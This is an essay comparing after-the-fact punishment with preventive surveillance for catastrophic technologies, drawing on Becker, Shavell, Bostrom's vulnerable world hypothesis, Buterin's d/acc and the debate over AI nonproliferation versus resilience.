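# Limiting the worst damage one offender can do, so that punishment after the fact is enough

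## Punishing afterwards or preventing beforehand: the basic choice

Governments can control harmful conduct in two main ways. They can let people act, then investigate violations and punish the offenders, or they can watch and restrict people to prevent violations. Most everyday law relies on punishment afterwards. Police and courts deal with theft, fraud and dangerous driving largely after the event, and every society accepts that some offenders get away. The argument for prevention gets stronger as the damage one person can do increases.

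In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example suited to punishment afterwards and another that requires prevention. The first is a version of global warming much worse than the real one. Greenhouse gases take time to build up and no single emitter matters much, so a government can hold polluters to account after the fact, and it is tolerable if a few escape. The second is a biotechnology so powerful that a single malicious use could start a pandemic and kill billions. A trial would come too late to help anyone, and Bostrom holds that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means of preventing misuse with almost perfect reliability.

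The cases differ more in how much harm one success does than in how hard the act is. Bostrom compares two technologies that each take a team of five semi-skilled people a year to use. One gives the team a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and the other gives it a biological agent that can kill billions from one point of release. He thinks most cities would probably survive in a world with the first technology, but a world with the second would probably lose its civilization within a few years.

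A rival proposal starts from the same comparison. If the pathogen is a problem because one release does so much harm, then defences that reduce the harm should bring the offence closer to those that ordinary law can handle. Bostrom partly allows for this. He says a period of vulnerability ends once technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop a weapon from causing unacceptable damage, but adds that such protection may not be possible against nuclear weapons.

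The dispute is over the *harm ceiling*, the most damage that a single violation can do given the defences in place. *Light enforcement* means investigating and punishing violations after they occur, and accepting that some will occur. *Preventive surveillance* means monitoring people so that the authorities can stop a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. It usually goes with *zero tolerance*, a standard under which even one successful violation counts as a failure of the system. Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* makes the broader claim that at some level of technology, civilization is extremely likely to be devastated unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

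### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

The economist Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three times at which the state can step in. It can act before the deed, as when a town fences its reservoir so that nobody can foul the water. It can punish the deed whether or not harm follows, as when an inspector fines a hotel for operating without sprinklers even though there has been no fire. Or it can wait for the harm, as tort law does when it makes a careless driver pay damages to a pedestrian he has injured.

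The state can respond to a single hazard in more than one way. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey article for a dictionary of economics, use the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The authorities can fine the firm for the tank, or wait until the tank ruptures and fine it for the spill. Punishment and prevention are also harder to separate when an offence has several steps. Shavell notes that his scheme treats each offence as one act, like firing a gun. In a fuller account, he says, the state might prevent the shooting because the man had already brandished the weapon. A state with no general surveillance therefore still has some ways to stop a crime in advance.

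Whether to punish afterwards or prevent beforehand depends partly on who knows more about the danger. If officials have no idea how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, it makes sense to wait for harm, because the harm itself is useful evidence. But if the state knows that an insecticide is carcinogenic and the farmer does not, the threat of a penalty does little to influence him. The state does better to ban the product or, where it can, tell him about the risk.

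The choice also depends on cost. Fencing a reservoir is cheaper than surrounding it with guards waiting to arrest polluters. On the roads, punishment is cheaper than prevention. Putting a police officer in every car would prevent a great deal of bad driving, but at an expense that Shavell calls absurd, so societies fine bad drivers instead.

His remaining consideration is whether punishment can deter. If the police can seldom find the person who polluted the reservoir, or if a firm that could do great damage owns very little, the threat of a penalty is weak and prevention becomes more attractive. The size of the harm matters in his analysis mainly because more damaging acts need heavier penalties to match, and beyond some level of harm no penalty is heavy enough.

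### Why the best number of offences is not zero

Light enforcement accepts that some violations will happen, and economists have treated it as sound policy since the late 1960s. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Gary Becker (1974) asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished". He admitted the wording was strange, but the question is equivalent to asking how much a society should spend on enforcing its laws.

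Becker's method is to add up everything that crime costs and look for the lowest total. On one side is the net damage from offences. If O is the number of offences, H(O) the harm they do and G(O) what the offenders gain, the net damage is

D(O) = H(O) − G(O).

The damage from crime has to be weighed against the cost of catching, convicting and punishing offenders. Becker cites estimates that crime cost the United States about $21 billion in 1965, almost 4 per cent of national income. More than $4 billion of that was public spending on police, courts and prisons. Spending more on police reduces the damage but raises the cost of enforcement. The best policy minimises the sum of the two, and Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, an encyclopedia entry on Becker's essay, calls the number of offences that remain under that policy the optimal amount of crime.

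That number is normally above zero because each further offence prevented tends to cost more than the last. For example, a patrol on the worst stretch of motorway stops many speeding drivers in an hour, while a patrol on a quiet lane at night may stop none for the same wages. George Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observes that a society with enough policemen could identify almost every speeding car but chooses not to because of the expense. Becker assumes this rising cost in his model and finds the assumption plausible.

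The resulting rule is to keep enforcing until the next unit of effort costs as much as it saves. Van den Bergh and Visscher (2008), in *Optimal Enforcement of Safety Law*, apply it to safety regulation and conclude that agencies should aim for an optimal level of violations rather than the lowest level they could reach. Suppose an offence does $1,000 of harm. A town that can prevent one for $200 should do so. If preventing another would cost $1,500, the town is $500 better off tolerating it.

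By the same arithmetic, if an offence does a billion dollars of harm, the town should keep spending long after it would have given up on the smaller offence, and the best number of violations may be close to zero. Stigler expects a society to come near complete enforcement only for crimes of enormous importance, and cites the tenacious pursuit of the men behind the great English train robbery and of Martin Luther King's killer. At the other extreme, Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, shows that when the harm from an act falls below some threshold, it can be best not to enforce the law at all. Under Becker's theory, then, how many violations a society should tolerate depends on how much harm each one does. A believer in preventive surveillance can accept the whole theory and still hold that some harms are so large that almost no violations should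 be tolerated.

### How large the fine has to be

Light enforcement also has to make up for the offenders it misses. *Deterrence* is dissuading people from an act by the prospect of punishment, and a person who expects to escape most of the time will discount that prospect. The standard correction goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, set it out as follows. Let h be the harm an act does, p the chance that the offender is punished and f the fine. Before acting, the offender faces an expected fine of p × f. For that to equal the harm, the fine must be

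f = h / p.

If the harm is $1,000 and the chance of punishment is one in four, the fine should be $4,000, so that the offender pays $1,000 on average, which equals the harm he does. Someone who would gain $700 from the act will then refrain, while someone who would gain $1,300 will go ahead. On this way of counting, society is $300 better off when he does, because his gain exceeds the loss to others.

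The formula also lets a government use harsher punishment in place of some enforcement. A fine of $10,000 with a one-in-ten chance of punishment has the same expected value of $1,000, and it needs less policing. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to enormous fines that almost nobody pays. But the calculation assumes that people care only about the average outcome. Most people dislike large gambles, so a smaller fine is enough to deter them and a huge one burdens them needlessly. Large fines can also conflict with public ideas of fairness. Shavell suggests that $10 or $20 may seem the right penalty for littering, even where the small chance of catching anyone calls for $200. Stigler adds that if the law punishes a minor assault as heavily as a murder, an attacker has no reason to stop at the assault.

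When a government chooses the probability of punishment, p, as well as the fine, f, it should set the expected fine somewhat below the harm. In Shavell's example, an act does $100 of harm, and the government can fine each offender up to their entire wealth of $10,000. A 1 per cent chance of punishment makes the expected fine exactly $100. If the government cuts the chance to 0.99 per cent, the expected fine drops to $99, and the only new offenders are people who gain between $99 and $100 from the act. Each of them causes a net loss of less than a dollar, while the government saves on enforcement.

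This argument counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. That is reasonable for a factory that pollutes while making something useful, but hard to accept for murder or arson. Stigler doubts that any society values what such criminals gain from their crimes. Polinsky and Shavell reply that leaving those gains out would change few of their conclusions, although it would raise the best level of both punishment and enforcement. The argument that matters for violent crime is the plainer one from the cost of policing, which does not depend on the offender's gain.

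The formula works only if the offender can pay and minds paying. A person or firm is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay for the harm it causes, so liability does not fully deter it. *Undeterrable offenders* would act whatever the punishment. Bostrom calls those among them who would destroy civilization the "apocalyptic residual".

### A ceiling on damage is different from a cap on liability

A harm ceiling limits how much damage an offender can do, unlike a legal cap on what the offender must pay. The cap leaves the damage unchanged and shifts part of the cost from the offender to the victims or the public.

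Suppose again that a firm has a chemical tank and, to use invented figures, that neglecting it will cause a spill that does $10 million of damage. The authorities trace one such spill in four, so under the formula the fine should be $40 million. If the law caps the firm's liability at $1 million, the expected payment is only $250,000, and a firm that saves $300,000 by skipping maintenance will skip it. The spill will still do $10 million of damage to the river. Now suppose there is no cap, but a containment wall around the tank limits the damage from any spill to $1 million. The right fine falls to $4 million and the expected payment is $1 million, which is more than the $300,000 saving, so the firm has good reason to maintain its tank. If it neglects the tank anyway and escapes detection, the spill does $1 million of damage instead of $10 million.

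In the formula, the cap limits the fine, f, without changing the harm, h, while the wall reduces h. An offender's wealth works like a legal cap, since, as Shavell points out, nobody can pay more than he has. Lowering the maximum harm may therefore reduce the necessary fine to an amount that offenders can pay, even if they could never have paid for the larger harm.

Defences can also deter people without any punishment. *Deterrence by denial* is dissuading people from an act by making it unlikely to achieve what they want. For example, a saboteur who hopes to poison a river has less reason to attack a tank behind a good wall. The wall is one small part of a society's *resilience*, its capacity to withstand harm, limit its spread and recover. A *ceiling failure* occurs when defences fail and the damage exceeds the supposed harm ceiling. If the wall cracks, for instance, authorities who had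 planned for a $1 million spill may face a $10 million one.

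## The case for preventing every attempt

There may be no way to limit the damage that some weapons can do. Bostrom bases the case for prevention on that possibility, starting with nuclear weapons, which turned out, by luck, to be hard to make.

### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear scientist of the day, had dismissed the idea of drawing useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment changes only this fact, so that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two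 sheets of glass.

Szilard could ask his colleagues to stop publishing, but few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the secret. Suppose he convinced Einstein, and together they persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Expelled students would wonder about the reason, and some would guess correctly. Disgruntled employees would talk, spies would carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it themselves. Seizing the ingredients would work little better. Civilization needs metal, and although the police could confiscate batteries and window panes, people would hide some of the batteries, and broken glass would lie around for years.

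Bostrom describes two possible endings. In the better one, nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious destroy many cities before harsh governments regain control. The survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities may execute anyone who owns forbidden materials. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more. The danger would return as soon as people relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

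Nobody in 1933 knew which world they lived in. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

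### What counts as devastation

The words "by default" refer to what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", a world order with three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns the act. Even well-run states, for example, never fully succeed in preventing murder. Second, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

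Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's people or cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent (1.2 billion people in a population of eight billion) is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression, by comparison, cut world GDP by about 15 per cent or less.

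He set the threshold lower than human extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government. He thinks even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

Surveillance of citizens mainly addresses one of the several dangers the hypothesis covers, technologies that put mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups, and the case for watching everyone rests on that danger. Surveillance does little when a state has strong reasons to launch a nuclear attack before its rival does, or when an experiment accidentally causes a catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that tighter domestic control could even make war between states more likely, because the bloodiest wars have depended on the power of modern states to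 tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

### Why punishment fails even if the police catch everyone

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Some would act out of ideological hatred or revenge, some as part of an extortion plot, some because of delusions, and some just to see what would happen. He argues that human character is so varied that almost any act, however self-defeating, will attract somebody. More people would consider such an attack after the first one had made it famous.

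His figure of one in a million is a judgement rather than an estimate from data. His evidence is that two organisations, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. This is good evidence that the residual contains somebody, but little help in judging whether it contains dozens of people or thousands.

The usual formula for fines cannot deter such people. Even if a government made punishment certain and as severe as any court could impose, they would still go ahead. Bostrom concludes that deterrence is inadequate against sufficiently destructive technologies "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught".

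Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk to civilization by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a future weapon will be. A technology that lets an ordinary person kill a million people might equally let them kill a hundred million, or everyone. Devastating civilization could therefore take anywhere from one willing user to thousands.

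His estimate is easy to reconstruct. Halving the residual makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the residual's old and new sizes. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, that gap is about 0.3 steps wide. If the uncertainty covers three steps, the chance that the number falls in the gap is about one in ten. If it covers six, the chance is about one in twenty.

### How many successes civilization can survive

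Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario crosses the threshold of civilizational devastation because hundreds of people, with no need to coordinate, would each destroy a city. No single bomber could do that much damage, since building hundreds of bombs and smuggling them into hundreds of cities would still be a formidable task. If a bomb took five people a year to build, as in "moderately easy nukes", fewer groups would succeed and the total damage might stay below the threshold. With a pathogen that takes the same effort, "moderately easy bio-doom", one success is enough. If a single attack is more destructive, the world can be vulnerable even when the attack is harder to carry out.

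Some invented figures show what the difference means for the police. Suppose 100 groups make an attempt, and the police have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average, one group gets through. If the groups are building bombs, the world can expect to lose about one city. If they are making the pathogen, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent,

and that one success may end civilization. To bring the chance below 1 per cent, the police would need to stop each group with a probability of about 99.99 per cent. The offenders and their effort are the same in both cases, so the argument for zero tolerance comes entirely from the damage that one success does.

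Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out other general remedies. Halting technological progress would mean ending invention almost everywhere, which he thinks would itself be catastrophic. Secrecy fails when other people can rediscover the idea. Controlling materials works for rare ingredients such as enriched uranium but not for common ones such as glass and batteries. Screening laboratory staff can help while only a few specialists can use a new technique, but not once amateurs can master it.

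Two measures remain. States would need policing reliable enough to stop even people whom no threat can deter, and the world would need a way to make every state adopt such policing.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches one form such policing might take, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements, surroundings and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches it. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may take off the tag only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. The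 software blurs intimate body parts, and other systems monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the full range of uses such a system could have.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 a person a year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not estimate what the scheme would cost to build today. He argues that at $140 a person it would probably save money even if no catastrophe ever threatened, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

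The system would also have to exist before anyone knew it was needed. Bostrom imagines that a biology laboratory publishes a result, and a week later a blogger posts a way that anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. The authorities might then have days or hours to respond, while a reliable monitoring network would take many years to build. He therefore considers a system that governments build in advance and leave largely unused until an emergency. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that it would carry some of the risks of a working system.

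Governments might also fail to act on a danger they can see. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, but achieved only limited disarmament over several decades. Bostrom admits that the record is mixed, since governments did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Fear could push them the other way. After a few major cities are destroyed, he expects strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, if that would prevent another attack. He is predicting this, not recommending it. Jailing everyone with a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack would produce about that ratio.

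### What Bostrom concedes

His conclusions are more cautious than the Panopticon suggests. He discusses the benefits of surveillance at length but says almost nothing about its dangers, because he considers them well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He claims that the possibility of a black ball is one more reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis.

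He also accepts that targeted controls would reduce some dangers. A few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so people would not need their own synthesis machines. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous organisms, and suppliers could check their customers. He wants funders to favour protective work such as monitoring outbreaks and improving air filters. He also proposes a smaller version of the Panopticon, in which only people on a list of "heightened concern" wear the tags. He thinks these measures cover special cases and may work only for a time.

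Although Bostrom accepts that good enough defences would end a period of vulnerability, he declines to rely on them. He supports speeding up protective inventions and slowing dangerous ones, but warns that protection may be much harder to develop than the weapon it is meant to stop. Destruction might even remain easier than protection at "technological maturity", when humanity has come close to the greatest control over nature it could ever achieve. In that case, waiting for better defences would never make the world safe.

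He raises this as a possibility and does not try to establish it for any particular weapon. "Easy nukes" makes it vivid because a city has little chance against blast and heat, but a defence that fails against a nuclear explosion may still work against a pathogen. The strength of his case against relying on defence therefore depends on facts about each technology.

### Keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists

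In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a national security proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. They expect deterrence to work between great powers, because a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so the proposal aims to limit what they can do. This policy is called *nonproliferation*, after the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

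They want governments to control access at three points:

- **Chips.** Sellers of the most advanced AI chips would need a licence and would have to report resales. Inspectors would visit data centres, and a chip could estimate its own location from signal delays and disable itself if somebody moved it to a forbidden country.
- **Model weights.** These are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who steals them can run the system. Developers would have to protect them against hackers and disloyal staff.
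- **Use.** AI companies would detect and block malicious requests, much as DNA companies screen orders for known pathogens.

These controls are much narrower than the Panopticon, since they monitor chips, companies and requests to AI systems rather than everyone's daily life. But the argument for them also depends on attackers having the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an engineered pathogen can multiply while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Defenders also have to fix every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. Power grids and water systems may run faulty software for years because operators cannot shut them down for repairs or the maker has gone out of business.

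They think defenders can sometimes win. For example, frequent updates make a browser such as Chrome much harder to attack than a water plant. They would let technologies that favour defence spread widely, and restrict those that favour attack and can cause catastrophic harm. Their test is therefore close to the harm ceiling, because the case for restriction weakens as the worst possible outcome becomes less severe.

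In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) traces disagreements about AI policy to whether AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the car. He grants that its economic effects have looked normal so far, with average growth and low unemployment. The alternative is that AI systems begin to build better AI systems, and dangerous abilities arrive faster than laws can adapt. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60 per cent.

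In a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan report that Thompson considers AI abnormal because it develops abilities that surprise even its makers. In his words, a plan based on that view "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep products that are too dangerous off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he leaves the regulations vague. Surprise is a reason for caution, but Thompson's argument, unlike Bostrom's, does not show how much damage one misuse could do, and the case for preventing every attempt depends on that.

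Kapoor and Narayanan object to nonproliferation itself and propose resilience instead. Nuclear controls could work because bombs need enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to avoid. The methods for building AI, by contrast, are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict the release of models and even paid access to them, and the restrictions would grow as the technology advanced.

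Hendrycks and colleagues regard chips as the equivalent of uranium. They cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to build a model and its performance on standard tests. This correlation supports controls on who can build a leading model much more strongly than controls on who can use one, because a terrorist may be able to download a model or pay for access without training anything.

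### Objections to total surveillance

Critics of the Panopticon worry first that officials would abuse it, for example by using the tags to follow political opponents. People who believed they were being recorded might also stop saying anything unconventional. Bostrom quotes a warning that a government could install cameras in homes and use them lawfully for years before others took them over and turned them against the public. He replies that designers could require several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and could hide anything officials don't need to see, an approach he calls "structured transparency". He does not claim to know how likely this is to work in practice.

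He also says that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. This limit fits poorly with his argument about cost. The Panopticon saves money only if the police also use it against ordinary crime, which gives governments a reason to widen its use.

A harder objection is that tyranny might become permanent. A regime that sees everything could detect a rebellion before it started. If a harmful ideology took over a world government, no other country would be left to show that a better system was possible. Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the danger of tyranny by preventing a worse one begun in a panic. Even if it increased the danger, he thinks the protection might be worth the risk. That depends on how likely each disaster is, and he gives no estimate for either.

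The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance could create the enemies it is supposed to stop. If monitoring drifted towards totalitarian rule, it would radicalise more people, and governments would respond with more monitoring. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but he also draws on scholarship about the nihilism of totalitarian movements.

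Bostrom's reasoning suggests the reply that if halving the residual reduces the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should not increase the risk by much more. But a government that oppressed people without being able to watch them all would make more enemies and gain little protection. Ćirković accepts that something like the Panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky world.

Because plotters are rare, even a low error rate would lead to many false accusations. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter and the system finds them all. If it wrongly accused one person in 10,000, it would jail a hundred innocents for each plotter. If it wrongly accused one person in 1,000, it would accuse about a thousand innocents for each plotter, or some eight million people worldwide. The defence is that an alarm need not lead to prison. In Bostrom's sketch, the officer usually begins by asking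 a question. Bostrom also suggests sending an anonymous version of the video to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten find it suspicious. Someone under weak suspicion might only lose access to dangerous equipment. These checks would spare many innocent people, but each adds delay and gives a real plotter another chance to pass unnoticed.

If a society relied on surveillance alone, nothing else would limit the damage when the software missed a team with a pathogen or a plotter got a job at a monitoring station. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that a breakthrough that made AI models much cheaper to train could defeat nonproliferation controls, and that the harm would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. Supporters of prevention can answer that surveillance does not rule out other measures. Bostrom wants better outbreak monitoring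 and air filters, and Hendrycks and colleagues call for several lines of defence. But years without an attack could lead a government to cut those measures as unnecessary, leaving it less prepared when surveillance failed.

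## The case for limiting the damage first

Suppose a plotter releases an engineered virus in a city where most buildings filter their air, clinics can soon test for the new disease, and laboratories can produce a vaccine within weeks. People fall ill and some may die, but the city survives. The police look for the culprit, a court punishes him if they find him, and the government compensates the victims and fixes whatever weakness he exploited. Such a state can miss an occasional plotter without disaster, so it does not have to watch everybody.

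Each step of this argument depends on the one before. Defences reduce the damage that one act can do, so society can survive a single failure. It can then investigate, punish, compensate and repair. It therefore doesn't need to stop every attempt, so universal monitoring is no longer justified.

Most of the argument's main advocates defend the claim that protection can lower the damage. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, based a political programme on it in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Kapoor and Narayanan also rely on it, as do Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann, who argue for protection that does not depend on a central authority (decentralized defence). Maxwell Tabarrok defends the argument's conclusion in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, which argues that widely shared protection makes a panopticon unnecessary.

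The step about investigating and punishing gets much less attention. Buterin even gives a reason to doubt it: somebody could release a virus that nobody could trace to its creator. The city in the example would still survive such an attack, but its police might not know whom to arrest.

Bostrom claims less than his critics suppose, as a reader of Tabarrok's essay objected, because he does not want total surveillance for every dangerous technology. The reader took him to think it necessary only against something like his hypothetical pathogen, but "easy nukes" would also call for it. Defences therefore answer Bostrom only if they work against the worst weapons as well as the ordinary ones.

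### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin calls his programme *d/acc*. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. In *d/acc* (2025), a sequel to his first essay, he says the aim is to build technologies that favour defence over attack without giving more power to central authorities. "Differential" comes from an older idea that Bostrom also supports, differential technology development, which means speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones.

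The programme covers physical attacks, disease, hacking and deception. Against physical attacks, Buterin emphasizes infrastructure that keeps working when long supply chains break. He says most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from supply chain failures rather than the explosions or initial radiation. If so, local supplies of food and power could reduce the maximum harm even from nuclear weapons, although they wouldn't protect people near the blast.

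He also argues that people can live under freer and more democratic government where defence is easy. His main example is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He credits its survival partly to clever politics and partly to its mountains. The anarchist societies of Zomia, a highland region of Asia, also kept their independence largely because of the terrain. Government was much less free on the open Eurasian steppe, where armies could move easily.

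A few well-chosen places cannot establish a general rule. Afghanistan is also mountainous, but its governments have rarely resembled Switzerland's. Mountains also keep out foreign armies, while surveillance is meant to catch people who already live in the country. A remote valley can protect a local tyrant as well as a free community, and Buterin accepts that weak central control can let local strongmen rob and oppress people.

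Buterin's argument is more convincing when he ties a particular defence to a particular freedom. The more secure the internet is, the less reason governments have to invade people's privacy in pursuit of each hacker. The faster scientists can make vaccines, the less reason there is to go after people who spread a disease. Better tools for detecting scams and falsehoods would leave less reason for censorship. Governments might continue the coercion anyway. Buterin adds that the approach has limits, since nobody wants to live in a world where everyone must wear body armour.

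Defence also makes it less necessary to agree on whom to punish. Buterin thinks groups without a central authority handle this badly, and mob justice is the usual example. He met a mild form of the problem while advising Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that divides a fund among projects according to small donations from the public. After some of the money went to Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, and many participants hated the idea. By contrast, people can block an account or install a spam filter without getting everyone else to agree that the sender deserves punishment.

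### How a defence can put a ceiling on an epidemic

Buterin illustrates his programme with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, and betting markets give a 60 per cent chance of at least 10,000 cases. Within a day or so of scientists sequencing it, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most people do nothing special and rely on the filters and ventilation that buildings already have. About 60 per cent follow a basic routine, wearing a mask when the tester beeps and staying at home if they test positive. After two months the outbreak is over, though twenty years earlier the disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

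The ceiling in this story depends on how many people each patient infects. The outbreak grows if that number is above one, and shrinks and eventually ends if it is below one.

Suppose that without defences each patient would infect three others, and that air filters cut this to 1.5. Suppose also that the 60 per cent who follow the routine infect only a third as many people as everyone else. The average becomes

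1.5 × (0.6 × ⅓ + 0.4) = 0.9.

Each original case then leads, on average, to 10 cases including itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). An attacker who infected 1,000 people directly would cause about 10,000 cases in all. Without defences, he might infect most of the population.

These figures are invented, but they show that this kind of limit can fail suddenly. If only 40 per cent of people followed the routine, each infected person would infect 1.1 others on average and the outbreak would keep growing. Buterin hopes to avoid compulsion, so his defence depends on enough people cooperating voluntarily, or on filters good enough that they don't need to.

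### Why he distrusts central control

Buterin cites the "freedom tag" from Bostrom's Panopticon as an example of extreme central control. He objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk" and gives Covid as an example. He thinks the disease may have come from government-funded research, though scientists still dispute this. He also complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that it spread through the air. An authority that makes such a mistake can mislead many people at once.

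Buterin worries even more about an authority that means harm. In the past, he says, even a despot had too little attention to watch every distant province. Modern surveillance can gather the information and AI can interpret it, so he fears that a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, could control an entire country. He looks for protection that does not require risking permanent tyranny, a risk Bostrom thinks might be worth taking.

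### Resilience in place of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar position in their work on AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy slowly, because firms must first build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that this slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, since an attacker need not wait for an organisation to adopt anything. For misuse, they rely on the balance between attackers and defenders and on society's ability to build resilience.

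Supporters of limiting the damage first cite computer security as their main precedent. When worms, programs that spread themselves from one machine to another, began causing billions of dollars of damage, the main response was to make software safer rather than restrict access to computers. Software makers improved browsers and operating systems, paid outsiders to report flaws, and got better at distributing repairs. Soon anyone could download automated tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders still benefited from these tools, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

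The change was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think earlier government action might have reduced the harm. The history they describe is good evidence that defenders can recover after attackers gain the advantage, as long as the attacks in the meantime are survivable. Deaths from an engineered virus can't be reversed the way a shopping site can be brought back online the next day.

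For AI, they want experts to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which often cannot afford to do it themselves. For biology, they want more checks on the steps after someone has the information for an attack, including obtaining materials and specialised equipment. Much of this work would be useful whether or not AI caused the danger. Air filters have the same advantage, since they can work against a natural virus, a laboratory leak or a deliberate attack without anyone having to predict which will come first.

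### When an intervention is extraordinary

Thompson calls for "extraordinary" regulation of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that officials expect and not harm that has already occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
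- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

They treat these as matters of degree. An intervention needs a stronger justification if it has more of the marks or if a less restrictive remedy is available. By this standard, the Panopticon would need a very strong justification, because it would record people before they had done anything, and nearly all of them would never have planned an attack. Punishing a convicted poisoner, by comparison, has none of the three marks.

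Having these marks does not prove that a measure is wrong, since many sensible laws have some of them. A fire code, for example, is precautionary and restricts careful hotel owners as well as careless ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but they object that people who want to keep dangerous AI from spreading have not said where the restrictions would stop. These people have not said, for example, whether governments would ban models that anyone can download, require approval for every new release, or stop researchers from moving abroad.

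They fear that governments would have to keep changing their response. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and even military confrontation, but governments did not have to rebuild the system every few years. AI advances much faster, and other technologies with both good and bad uses will follow it. If governments treated each one as an emergency, their powers over what people may build and publish could keep growing.

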